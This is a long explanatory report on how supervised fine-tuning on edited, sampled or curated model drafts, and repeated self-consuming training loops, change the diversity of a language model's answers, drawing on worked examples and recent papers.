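Training on edited drafts narrows a model's answers if the edited drafts vary less than what the model would have written itself. Training on unedited drafts doesn't narrow them on average, if the developer samples the drafts at temperature 1 and keeps them all. Other ways of sampling or choosing drafts do narrow the model's answers, and edits can narrow or widen them. Much of this follows from the mathematics of SFT. Experiments with stories and code support parts of it, but they are indirect evidence because they involved no human editors.

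### What a model learns from its own text

Suppose a model gives one of three answers to the question about the barking dog. It recommends a polite note with probability 0.6, a chat at the door with probability 0.3 and an evening dog walk with probability 0.1.

SFT on one of these answers makes it more likely and the others less likely, and the push is larger when the answer was unlikely to begin with. If the model has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way, a training step changes the scores in these proportions:

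| Answer in the demonstration | Note | Chat | Dog walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note (60% of drafts) | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Chat (30% of drafts) | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Dog walk (10% of drafts) | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Average over all drafts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The note gets many small pushes and the dog walk gets a few large ones, so they cancel out.

The same holds for any model and any set of answers. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise a quantity fastest. Over answers y that come from the model itself:

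average of ∇log p(y) = sum of p(y) × ∇log p(y) = sum of ∇p(y) = ∇(sum of p(y)) = ∇1 = 0

The second step holds because ∇log p = ∇p / p, and the last because probabilities add up to 1. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive this for single tokens in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* and call such training a fixed point.

The same holds for later training steps, as long as the drafts stay the same. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) rewrite the SFT loss as a distance between the model's probabilities and the proportions in the data, plus a constant. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the proportions, which here they do from the start.

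Whether training on drafts narrows a model's answers therefore depends on which model the developer trains. Training an assistant on its own drafts would leave it unchanged on average. But pretrained models tend to give more varied answers than assistants do, so the same drafts could narrow the answers of a pretrained model being trained to become the next assistant.

### Variety lost before editing

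Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, because the text then contains fewer mistakes. At temperature T, an answer with probability p appears in this proportion:

share of drafts = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all answers)

At a temperature of 0.7, the note's share rises from 0.6 to 0.69, and the dog walk's share falls from 0.1 to 0.05. A model that learned these proportions exactly would have a Vendi Score of 2.1 instead of 2.5. The example treats an answer as a single choice, but real software applies the temperature to each token, so the effect on complete answers can be larger or smaller.

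The effect grows if the trained model also runs at a low temperature, because the two temperatures multiply, as Zhang and colleagues show. A model that has fully learned from drafts sampled at 0.7, and then runs at 0.7, behaves like the original at 0.49. Its users would have got the dog walk 5% of the time before training, and now get it 2% of the time.

Many systems also drop unlikely tokens before sampling. A top-p setting of 0.8, for instance, keeps only the most likely options, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 0.8. In the example, this removes the dog walk, and training then keeps pushing its probability towards zero.

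Choosing among drafts can have a much bigger effect than temperature. Suppose each editor sees two drafts and keeps the better one:

| How the drafts enter the data | Note | Chat | Dog walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all drafts | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.7, all drafts | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8, all drafts | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Best of two; everyone prefers the note, then the chat | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
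| Best of two; a third of editors favour each answer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When all editors have the same taste, picking the better of two drafts nearly eliminates the dog walk. But if their favourites are evenly split, and they pick at random when their favourite is missing, their choices cancel out. The more the editors agree, the more selection narrows the data. Using a single reward model to pick every response is like using editors who all have the same taste.

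Small samples also reduce variety. In ten drafts, there is a 35% chance that the dog walk never appears (0.9¹⁰). It will be overrepresented in some other sets of ten, so its average share stays at 10%, but the average variety still falls. If the chance that two of the model's answers match is s, then for a model that fits n drafts exactly:

average chance that two answers match = s + (1 − s)/n

Here s is 0.46. It is 0.51 with ten drafts and 0.465 with a hundred. This exaggerates the effect for an assistant, which learns from thousands of prompts at once and doesn't usually memorise the answers to each one.

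Huang and colleagues study the same noise mathematically. They show that if a model draws fresh samples from itself at every step, its entropy (a measure of how spread out its answers are) falls on average, though any single step can raise it. This result holds under a condition on how entropy depends on the model's parameters. In one round of SFT the drafts are fixed, so noise can't build up in this way, but it might if the developer repeats the whole process.

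### Training on raw drafts of code

Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, trained models on their own unedited text. They took about 10,000 programming problems, had each of six models write one solution to each, and trained every model on its own solutions. They removed empty responses and one-line stubs but never checked whether a solution was correct. They then tested the models on 131 new problems, counting how often one attempt succeeded and how often at least one of five did:

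| Model | Draft temperature | One attempt | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% → 16.2% | 23.0% → 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% → 57.8% | 67.5% → 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% → 68.2% | 76.7% → 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% → 74.4% | 86.1% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% → 55.3% | 53.5% → 71.6% |

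If a model always makes the same attempt, five attempts are no better than one. Training improved the four Qwen models' scores more with five attempts than with one, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that it preserved or increased variety. The difference was largest for the two models whose drafts were sampled at the highest temperatures, which fits the temperature formula. Llama, the only model whose drafts were sampled at a temperature below 1, gained less with five attempts than with one, but so did GPT-OSS, whose drafts were sampled at 1.2.

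This measures variety only indirectly, because it counts successes rather than different solutions. Most models also ran at different sampling settings before and after training, but settings alone don't explain the Qwen gains. When the team tried a range of temperatures on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its best result for five attempts at hard problems was still 19.4 percentage points below the trained model's.

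The team also trained this model on drafts sampled at a temperature of 2, without removing unlikely tokens. About 62% of these drafts contained no usable code, and some turned into multilingual gibberish halfway through. The model's success rate on one attempt still rose to 48.1%. It evidently learned something from how the team sampled the drafts, even when they were useless as examples. A company that checks its edited drafts only for quality could miss this kind of influence.

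Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing positions in a program where only one token is right from positions where several would work, such as the choice between a loop and a recursive call. Training on drafts sampled at high temperature, with the unlikely tokens removed, can make errors less likely at the first kind of position and spread probability more evenly among the workable options at the second. The model's total entropy can therefore fall even as its useful choices become more varied. An answer about a barking dog also has both kinds of position, in its grammar and its advice, so a fall in total entropy wouldn't show that the advice had become less varied.

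### When edits widen the range

Edits change the average push on the model, and the zero-gradient result shows by how much. For drafts that come from the model at temperature 1, the gradient over the raw drafts averages to zero, so subtracting it makes no difference:

average gradient on edited drafts = average of [∇log p(edited version) − ∇log p(draft)]

The bracket is zero for every draft an editor leaves unchanged, so only the edited drafts change the model on average, even if they are a small part of the data.

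Suppose editors replace a third of the notes, half of them with the chat and half with the dog walk. The proportions become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the Vendi Score rises from 2.5 to 2.9. If they instead replace half of the dog walks with the note, perhaps because the guidelines favour conventional advice, the proportions become 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, and the score falls to 2.2.

Editors can widen the range of answers even if they all make the same kind of edit. If they all turned a third of the notes into dog walks, the shares would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which is more varied than before. Such edits narrow the range when they favour an answer that is already common, or when they go so far that a once-rare answer dominates.

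In Baumler and colleagues' study, the edited texts varied more in style than the raw drafts but less than what people wrote alone. The study didn't train any models, but a model trained on the edited texts would probably fall between models trained on the other two in how much its style varied.

There is less reason to expect the model's advice to become more varied. Editors mostly keep a draft's content, and a recommendation they keep adds nothing to the average change that training makes to the model.

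Low temperature can also hide the variety that editors add. Suppose a draft has ten places where an editor might make a change, and editors change each one 30% of the time, independently of the others. If a model learned this perfectly and sampled at temperature 1, only 3% of its answers would have no changes (0.7¹⁰). At temperature 0, it would choose the more likely option at every place, so none of its answers would have any changes.

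### A model that copied the draft

This could partly explain why the HelpSteer3 reviser, which Wang and colleagues trained on human edits, returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback pointed out clear problems. The human editors' data contained no unchanged copies.

Wang and colleagues tentatively blame the loss function, but they also had the reviser always choose its most likely next token. When many edits are possible and each is fairly unlikely, copying can be the most likely choice at every step, even for a model that has learned that people usually change something.

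To fix this, they trained the model not to return drafts unchanged. They built preference data that ranked a good edit above either an edit that ignored the feedback or an exact copy of the draft, with equal numbers of each. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to improve the reviser, which stopped returning exact copies. Quality scores rose slightly on two of three tests, but the rise on the hardest was well within the margin of error, and the score on the easiest fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

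The reviser is only an analogy for an assistant that learns from edited drafts, because the reviser could copy the draft it was given, while an assistant sees only the user's prompt. The reviser's drafts also came from other models. The risk in both cases is that many small, scattered edits may leave the model's most likely answer unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to training an assistant on edited drafts, with models as the editors. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct drafted eight responses to each of about 22,000 prompts, other models gave feedback and edited them, and another model picked the best. The team then trained the original model to give the chosen response directly. Its score on a test of difficult questions rose from 85.0 to 88.4, and its answers on another test became 14% longer. Neither result shows whether its answers became less varied. Picking one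 response out of eight could have narrowed the training data regardless of how the edits affected it.

### Narrowing without edited drafts

An assistant usually gives less varied answers than the pretrained model it came from, whether or not its training data included edited drafts. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues as part of the evidence that SFT and learning from human preferences can make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, even as people judge them more helpful. *NoveltyBench* (2025), which tests whether models can give several distinct, valid answers, first reported that this narrowing can be worse in larger models.

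Springer and colleagues confirmed the pattern in two model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked pretrained models and the matching assistants to continue stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story with single words for eight features, such as its genre, location and main character's name, and the team measured variety by the entropy of these labels. Larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger assistants mostly wrote less varied ones. Asking an assistant to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one go, made its stories more varied, but still less varied than the pretrained models' stories.

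These comparisons can't show which stage of training did the damage, since the companies had already finished their assistants. So the team pretrained its own models and gave them one round of SFT on Tülu 3, a public set of instruction data. They also tested a remedy, annotation-anchored training. The entropy scores for stories, where higher means more varied, were:

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
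|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

Ordinary SFT reduced variety at every size, and reduced it more when the team used more examples or the model fitted them more closely. Springer and colleagues argue that the instruction data covers a narrower range of ideas than the pretraining data, and that the model learns this narrower range from SFT along with the intended way to respond.

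They tested this explanation with SimpleStories, two million synthetic stories labeled for features such as topic. They built training sets of about 200,000 stories each, with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics, and other sets with 8, 12 or 23 kinds of narrator or persona. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories. This is the best evidence here that narrow demonstrations produce a narrow model, because the team varied the range of content while keeping the number of examples about the same. But removing whole topics is a cruder change than editing drafts, and editors might reduce variety much less.

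The results also show that narrowing caused by SFT itself could easily be blamed on editing. If a company trains a pretrained model on edited drafts, the model's answers will probably become less varied, but they might have narrowed just as much if people had written the demonstrations from scratch. The two causes can also overlap, because drafts from an assistant that SFT has already narrowed carry that narrowing into the new data unless editors undo it.

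### Protecting ideas from the training data

Annotation-anchored training is meant to change how a model writes without changing which ideas it chooses. During pretraining, the developer puts short descriptive tags before each passage. For example, one passage about a woman leaving for the city has tags for family relationships, literature and departure. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text.

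The developer then adds tags to the responses in the SFT data but leaves the tags out of the loss, so that the model learns how to write a response for given tags without learning which tags are common in the new data. When a user asks for something, the model first generates tags from what it learned in pretraining. It then writes a response to fit them, and the user sees only the response.

In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap between the ordinary assistant and the pretrained model. Average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning were almost identical, at 62.3% and 62.4%. The anchored model also wrote more varied responses in conversation tests, including one from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a paper on the similarity of different models' answers to open-ended questions.

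The story scores may overstate how well the method works. The model that wrote the tags for training also labelled the finished stories and judged their quality, and several of the tags describe the same features that the diversity score counts. The conversation tests are less prone to this problem because they used embeddings. Some of the extra variety was also odd. One fairy tale opened with a soaring crime rate and an "alarming decline in the medical field".

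The method is hard to add to an existing model. When the team used the tags in SFT but not in pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT (6.64) than to the full method (7.67). Leaving out the tags when generating stories also removed most or all of the gain.

For edited drafts, the method would help only with the choice of ideas. The model would still learn any stock phrases that the editors all leave in place, because the loss is computed on every word of the response.

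### An experiment to isolate editing

To measure the effect of editing, a company could train copies of one model on the same prompts, some with answers written from scratch and others with edited drafts. It would randomly assign annotators to write or edit and keep other conditions equal. The same model would generate the drafts at temperature 1, without excluding any tokens from sampling, and the company would keep every draft, including those that needed no changes.

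| Comparison | Effect it would measure |
|---|---|
| Raw drafts against no further training | whether unedited drafts really change nothing on average |
| Edited drafts against raw drafts | the edits |
| Answers written from scratch against edited drafts | starting from a draft |
| Edited drafts sampled at 0.7 against those sampled at 1 | low temperature |
| Edited best-of-two drafts against edited single drafts | selection |

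The first comparison is a check on the setup. If training on raw drafts noticeably reduced variety, the cause would be some part of the training other than the editing, such as too few examples, and the other results would be hard to interpret. Several training runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

Each copy would then answer a few hundred new prompts many times at the same temperature. The company would measure quality, and it would measure the variety of wording, style and recommendations separately because edits may increase one kind of variety without changing another. It should also repeat the test at a low temperature, where the editors' contributions may disappear.

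The company should repeat the whole experiment with a pretrained model, using drafts from the assistant. The zero-gradient result doesn't apply there, because the drafts come from a different model. If people edit the drafts too lightly to restore the pretrained model's range, the loss of diversity should be greater than in the first run.

*Beemo* would allow a cheap pilot study but wouldn't settle the question because its drafts come from several models and leave out the best and the worst.

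## What happens when a model is retrained on its own edited or selected output many times?

A model repeatedly retrained on its own output becomes less varied, and this happens faster if everyone who selects the output has the same taste. Adding new human writing in each round limits the loss. Selectors with different preferences can also limit it, as can edits that replace the model's ideas as well as its wording. The evidence is indirect and largely mathematical. The experiments used small models, many of them image generators, and programs selected and corrected the output instead of human annotators.

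### How chance removes rare answers

Researchers call this repeated training a self-consuming loop. In the simplest version, a developer samples some answers from a model, trains the next version to give each answer exactly as often as it appeared in the sample, discards the old data, and repeats the process with the new version.

Retraining on unedited drafts leaves the model unchanged on average in each round, but chance can still remove a rare answer. In the barking-dog example, the model recommends the note 60% of the time, the chat 30% and the dog walk 10%. A sample of ten answers has a 35% chance of missing the dog walk. If it does, the next version never recommends the dog walk, so no later sample can contain it.

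Eventually only one answer remains. If the developer ran many such loops, the note would win in 60% of them, the chat in 30% and the dog walk in 10%. The dog walk's average share across all the loops would still be 10%, but each model would have lost all its variety. For n samples per round, the loss after t rounds is, on average:

chance that two answers differ = starting chance × (1 − 1/n)^t

The chance here starts at 0.54. After ten rounds, it falls to 0.19 with ten samples per round, but only to 0.49 with a hundred. Larger samples slow the loss without stopping it. Real models lose answers less completely than this, because they can still give answers that their latest training data doesn't contain.

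Two papers from 2023 made the problem widely known. In one, Shumailov and colleagues found that simple statistical models and image generators lost variety when they learned from their own output. According to Briesch and colleagues, language models in the same paper also lost quality over repeated fine-tuning, though less severely, and keeping some original data helped. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, think the likely cause is that such loops remove the least probable kinds of output. They also describe the other paper, in which Alemohammad and colleagues compared loops that used only model output, reused the original data as well, or added fresh real data each time. Only the loop with fresh data avoided degradation.

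### Fifty generations of logic expressions

Briesch and colleagues measured the loss of diversity in a small language model with about 10.6 million parameters. They trained it on 10,000 logic expressions that all evaluated to true, such as "not ( True and False )". The model then generated 10,000 new expressions, and the team trained a new model from scratch on a dataset that included them. They repeated this for 50 generations and measured diversity by the number of edits needed to turn one expression into another.

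| What each new dataset contained | Loss of diversity after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 100% |
| 90% of the previous dataset and 10% new output | 68% |
| Equal parts of the original data and each generation's output | 30% |
| All earlier data, plus new output | about 36% |
| All earlier data, plus a batch of 90% new output and 10% fresh data | 22% |
| All earlier data, plus a batch of 75% new output and 25% fresh data | about 11% |

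In the first loop, the model wrote the same expression 10,000 times from generation 39 on. The diversity score was already falling steeply while the number of different expressions stayed steady for roughly ten generations. That number then dropped to around 400 by generation 15 and below ten by generation 21. A developer who only checks for exact duplicates would therefore notice the problem late.

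The output also became more accurate, but this depended on the starting data. By the sixth generation of the first loop, every expression was true. When the team started with only false expressions, the loop produced only false ones. Of five loops started with an equal mix, two shifted towards true expressions over ten generations, one shifted towards false ones, and two stayed balanced. So the loop amplified whatever was already common, and when neither kind was more common, chance could decide which one became so.

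The team sampled at temperature 0.8, so sampling error is probably not the only cause. If a model fit its data exactly in every round, the temperatures would multiply, and after ten rounds it would behave like the original at temperature 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The experiment can't separate this sharpening from sampling error. Most of the results also come from a single run per setting.

### Does keeping the old data prevent collapse?

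A developer can keep earlier data when retraining a model on its own output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the earlier data with adding to it. The team trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the team trained a fresh model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

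When new stories replaced old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting real test stories, and they did so faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1. By the tenth round, the smallest model was writing sentences like "It was other." When new stories were added to the old ones instead, the prediction error stayed level or fell for every model size and both temperatures. The larger dataset can't fully explain this, because the error still rose, though more slowly, when the old stories were replaced with a collection of new ones that grew just as large.

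A simpler model, a straight-line fit with random noise, helps explain the difference. If each round's data replaces the previous round's, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing. If the data accumulates, round i adds error in proportion to 1/i², because the new data is a shrinking part of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

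Keeping old data can limit error, but some variety can still be lost. In the team's experiment with generated faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The logic-expression loop that kept all its earlier data and added no fresh data also lost about 36% of its diversity. Keeping earlier demonstrations is an easy precaution, but these experiments used unselected model output, and selection creates a pressure toward lower diversity that larger samples can't remove.

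### When people choose the output

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies loops in which a model is retrained on a curated selection of its own output. One example is JourneyDB, a dataset of images generated by Midjourney. Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and only the enlarged images enter the dataset.

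Their model of a choice gives each draft x a reward r(x), a number for how much people like it. When someone picks from K drafts:

chance of picking x = e^r(x) ÷ (sum of e^r over all K drafts)

The next version of the model learns the proportions of the chosen drafts exactly:

next probability of x = current probability of x × H(x)

H(x) is K times the average chance of picking x when it competes with K − 1 other drafts from the same model. An answer becomes more common if H(x) is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. H(x) can't exceed K, so picking from two drafts can at most double an answer's probability in one round. As K grows, H(x) approaches e^(r(x)) divided by the average of e^r over the model's answers.

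Ferbach and colleagues prove that after enough rounds of retraining without fresh data, all the probability goes to the answers with the highest reward. Answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. The average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r, so the process continues until people like all the remaining answers equally.

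They also connected this process to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When each choice is made from many drafts, t rounds of curation and retraining have the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight 1/t. Each extra round therefore lets the model move further from the original, even if the developer only uses supervised fine-tuning.

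Suppose the note and the chat are equally likely at first, and people favour the note by 1.5 to 1. With many drafts per choice, the odds of the note multiply by 1.5 in each round. After five rounds they are 7.6 to 1, which gives the note 88% of the answers, and after ten rounds it has 98%. If a fifth of each round's data is fresh and evenly split between the two answers, the note's share p changes like this instead:

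next p = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5p ÷ (1.5p + 1 − p)

| Share of answers that recommend the note | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many drafts per choice, no fresh data | 60% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Two drafts per choice, no fresh data | 55% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Many drafts per choice, a fifth fresh | 58% | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| Two drafts per choice, a fifth fresh | 54% | 63% | 66% | 68% |

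The preference in this example is mild, since someone shown one draft of each kind would still pick the chat 40% of the time. But after ten rounds with many drafts and no fresh data, users would get the chat only 2% of the time. Fresh data prevents this because it keeps the chat at 10% or more of the training data in every round, however rarely people select it.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing in real data keeps a model close to that data, but their guarantee requires more than half of the data to be real with two drafts per choice, and more than three quarters with four. The example stabilizes with much less real data, so a loop that doesn't meet the condition won't necessarily collapse.

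A test of the theory used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images, and a selection rule based on an image classifier kept 2,500 for retraining. When the rule favoured aeroplanes, the generator eventually produced almost nothing else.

A second rule favoured any image that the classifier could identify with confidence. The classes became steadily more unequal, even though the rule wasn't meant to prefer any of them, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. They stayed roughly equal when two thirds of the data consisted of real photographs. Guidelines for annotators could have a similar effect. If they ask for clear answers to a question about a barking dog, and a polite note is easier to explain clearly than an arrangement to walk the dog, people will keep selecting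 the note even if they don't prefer it as a solution.

### When people edit the output

Editors can add answers that the model would rarely or never have given. Gillman and colleagues represent this with a correction function, which mixes the model's distribution p with an ideal distribution p*, the closest that this kind of model can get to the real data:

corrected distribution = (p + γp*) ÷ (1 + γ)

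The number γ sets the strength of the correction. At γ = 0 nothing changes, and at γ = 1 half of the training examples effectively come from the ideal distribution. For λ corrected examples per real one, the paper proves that the loop stays near the best possible model if it starts close enough and:

λ × (1 + εL/α) < (1 + γ) ÷ (2 + γ)

Here ε is the distance between the ideal distribution and the real data. Near the best model, L limits how much the curvature of the training objective varies between examples, and α measures how strongly the objective pulls the model back. If ε is 0, the guarantee covers loops with up to half as many synthetic examples as real ones without correction, up to two thirds as many at γ = 1, and never more than an equal number. It doesn't cover developers who train mostly on model output, though their loops may still be stable.

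Gillman and colleagues tested correction on a model that animates human figures from written descriptions. They used a physics simulator to change each generated animation to the nearest movement that a body could make. After 50 generations of retraining without this correction, the figures' movements did not match the descriptions, and their legs went through the floor. With the correction, the model avoided collapse even when it trained on as many synthetic examples as real ones.

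In another test, the team corrected each generated handwritten digit by replacing it with the nearest of 16 average images of that digit. After 50 rounds, the model still produced legible digits, while many of the uncorrected model's digits had become illegible. But the corrected data contained at most 16 different images of each digit, so most of the variety in the training data had to come from the real examples mixed in. An editor who relies on a stock template could likewise improve a model's answers while making the edited data less varied.

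Human edits only partly resemble the correction function, which requires edits that move the data towards the ideal distribution and include its full range. Editors in the study of personal messages moved drafts towards their own styles, so for style, their edits partly meet this requirement. But editors mostly keep a draft's content, so for recommendations γ may be close to 0, and anchoring on the draft may influence even the answers they rewrite.

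If editors replace the model's recommendations with independent ideas of their own in a tenth of the drafts, without selecting among drafts first, each round of editing and retraining removes a tenth of the gap between the model's recommendations and theirs. After ten rounds, 35% of the gap remains. If they replace 2% of the recommendations, 82% remains. The model moves towards the editors' preferences, so its recommendations become more varied only if the editors' own answers are varied. If the guidelines lead every editor to recommend the note, repeated editing will make the model recommend it too.

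Editing can also offset selection. The calculation with a fifth of fresh data applies equally to people who pick from many drafts and then replace the recommendation in a fifth of the chosen ones, half with the note and half with the chat. The note's share still settles at 76%. If they replace only 5%, it settles at 93%, so light editing would do little to counter even a mild shared preference.

### When people disagree

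So far, everyone who selects drafts has had the same taste. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, instead let two conflicting preferences take turns. The first governs a choice with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, so the update becomes:

next probability of x = current probability of x × [q × H₁(x) + (1 − q) × H₂(x)]

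The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the model keeps producing both kinds of favoured answer indefinitely, in proportions close to q and 1 − q. Suppose people who favour the note by ten to one make 60% of the choices (q = 0.6), and people who favour the chat by ten to one make the rest. The paper's bounds put the note's long-run share between 56% and 67%, and solving the update directly gives 62%. If both groups favoured their answer by only 1.5 to 1, the theorem would guarantee nothing, because each group would too often pick the other's favourite.

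The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each choice is among a very large number of drafts, and the model fits the chosen ones exactly.
- The preferences never change, and the two groups have different favourites.
- The model gives both favourites some probability at the start.
- Every other kind of answer loses probability in each round. This can fail if a compromise appeals to both groups.

The number of drafts people choose from matters a great deal. Suppose 60% of people always pick a note over a chat and 40% always pick the chat. With two drafts, the note wins 60% of the mixed pairs, just as it does when everyone has the same mild preference. The note therefore reaches 89% after ten rounds and eventually replaces the chat, even though 40% of people always prefer the chat.

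With more drafts, the chat survives. When it is rare, a set of K drafts is about K times as likely to include it as a single draft is. Only its supporters pick it, so it can recover only if they make more than 1/K of the choices. With the same 60–40 split, the note settles at 80% for three drafts, 68% for four and 60% for ten. Annotators for Llama 3 compared two responses at a time, which would be too few to protect a minority preference in a loop like this.

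Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment for 25 rounds with rules that each favoured a different class. They reported the entropy of the classes, which can be converted into an equivalent number of equally common classes. That number was about 1.0 with one rule, 3.0 with two rules used equally often, and 5.4 with five.

Much less diversity survived when the preferences were unequal. When one preference governed 30% of choices and the other 70%, the equivalent number of classes was again about 1.0. If the two preferences have clearly different favourites, the theory predicts about 1.8, with the weaker preference keeping 30% of the images. Real training may therefore preserve minority preferences less well than the proof suggests.

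The same paper includes the experiment closest to training an assistant. In each of 30 rounds, the language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote 500 responses, other models scored them for helpfulness or safety, and the team fine-tuned Qwen on the selected responses. The share of unique two-word sequences was near 0.60 when selection alternated equally between the two criteria, and between 0.47 and 0.49 when it used only one.

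This supports the idea that mixed criteria slow the narrowing of wording, but it doesn't show whether the ideas stayed varied. A difference in response length could also explain part of the gap. Even in the theory, conflicting preferences protect only the answers that some group favours, so if nobody especially likes the dog walk, it disappears along with the nonsense.

### Careless and hostile choices

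Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that hires people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform. The update has the same form as the one for conflicting preferences, with hostile users as the second group. The model's average reward, as judged by genuine users, still rises if the two groups' preferences are positively correlated, but it may fall or fluctuate if they are negatively correlated. Adding real data doesn't restore the guarantee that the reward will rise, though the proof doesn't show that harm is inevitable.

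Careless annotators are probably a more common problem than saboteurs. Random choices are unrelated to genuine preferences, so they slow the narrowing but don't stop it. In the example with many drafts and a 1.5-to-1 preference, the chat's share eventually shrinks by a third each round. If a fifth of the choices are random, it still shrinks by 27%. Random choices only reproduce the model's current mix of answers, whereas a person who writes a new answer can bring back one that the model has stopped giving.

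### Models that learn from one another

Companies also train models on the output of other companies' models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Orca, which learned from responses by ChatGPT and GPT-4. The paper treats such models as a network in which each learns from its own real data and a weighted mixture of the models' output.

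If the exchange is symmetrical, every model uses λ synthetic examples per real one, and each reproduces the average of its training data exactly, then once the models have settled:

variance between models ≤ variance between their real datasets ÷ (1 + λμ)²

The number μ measures how well connected the network is. It is 0 if the network splits into separate parts and 1 if every model draws equally on all the models, including itself. When μ is 1 and there are equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the variance between models falls to at most a quarter of the variance between their datasets. With four synthetic examples per real one, it falls to at most a twenty-fifth.

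This formula compares the models' average output and doesn't measure the range of answers each model gives. Suppose one model recommends only notes and another only chats. If they learn from each other, each may start to recommend both notes and chats. Each model's users then get more variety, but switching to the other model helps them less. Using several companies' models to write drafts could have the same mixed effect.

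In an experiment with four image generators, each given a different part of CIFAR-10 as real data, stronger and denser exchange between them generally made them more alike. The generators that learned only from themselves stayed different, but mostly because their output had become unstable, so high diversity between models isn't necessarily useful.

### How well does the theory fit real assistants?

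The proofs about selection assume that a model reproduces its training data exactly, which real fine-tuning doesn't do. Suppose each round moves the model only halfway from its old proportions to those in the data. In the example with many drafts and no fresh data, the note then reaches 73% after five rounds instead of 88%, and 87% after ten instead of 98%. Incomplete training slows the narrowing but doesn't change the end result. The equations also leave out that what a model learns from one prompt may change its answers to others.

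The assumption that preferences stay fixed is just as doubtful. Developers revise their guidelines and remove habits they notice, as Meta did with emojis, which can reverse the pressure on a particular kind of answer. But people's preferences may also follow the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) allows for this by letting the two change together, and warns of both drifting preferences and a collapse in diversity. If editors come to prefer the note because they have read so many drafts that recommend it, the narrowing will speed up.

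Real loops are also much shorter than 50 generations. Meta reported six rounds for Llama 3. With no fresh data, six rounds of a 1.5-to-1 preference would take the note from 50% to 92% if each choice were made among many drafts, and to 77% if it were made between two. So even a short loop could matter. But Meta also collected new human judgements in each round, and there is no reason to think its annotators favoured any answer by exactly that ratio.

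The loop can continue from one product to the next if a company uses its old assistant to draft training data for a new one. Starting from a new pretrained model interrupts the loop, because pretraining on human text can bring back answers that the old assistant had stopped giving. This works less well as more of the text on the web comes from models. Ferbach and colleagues point out that people have often selected the model-generated text and images that they post online.

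## Do a model's verbal habits return through its training data?

A model's verbal habits can return through its training data, judging by OpenAI's account of how its models came to overuse the word "goblin". But a reward started that habit, and the habit returned through model output reused in training, not through drafts that people had edited. Experiments show that a model can also pick up preferences from text in which no reader could find them. None of these experiments tested whether human editing would stop the preferences from passing to the model.

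### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics in November 2025, after the model's launch, because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

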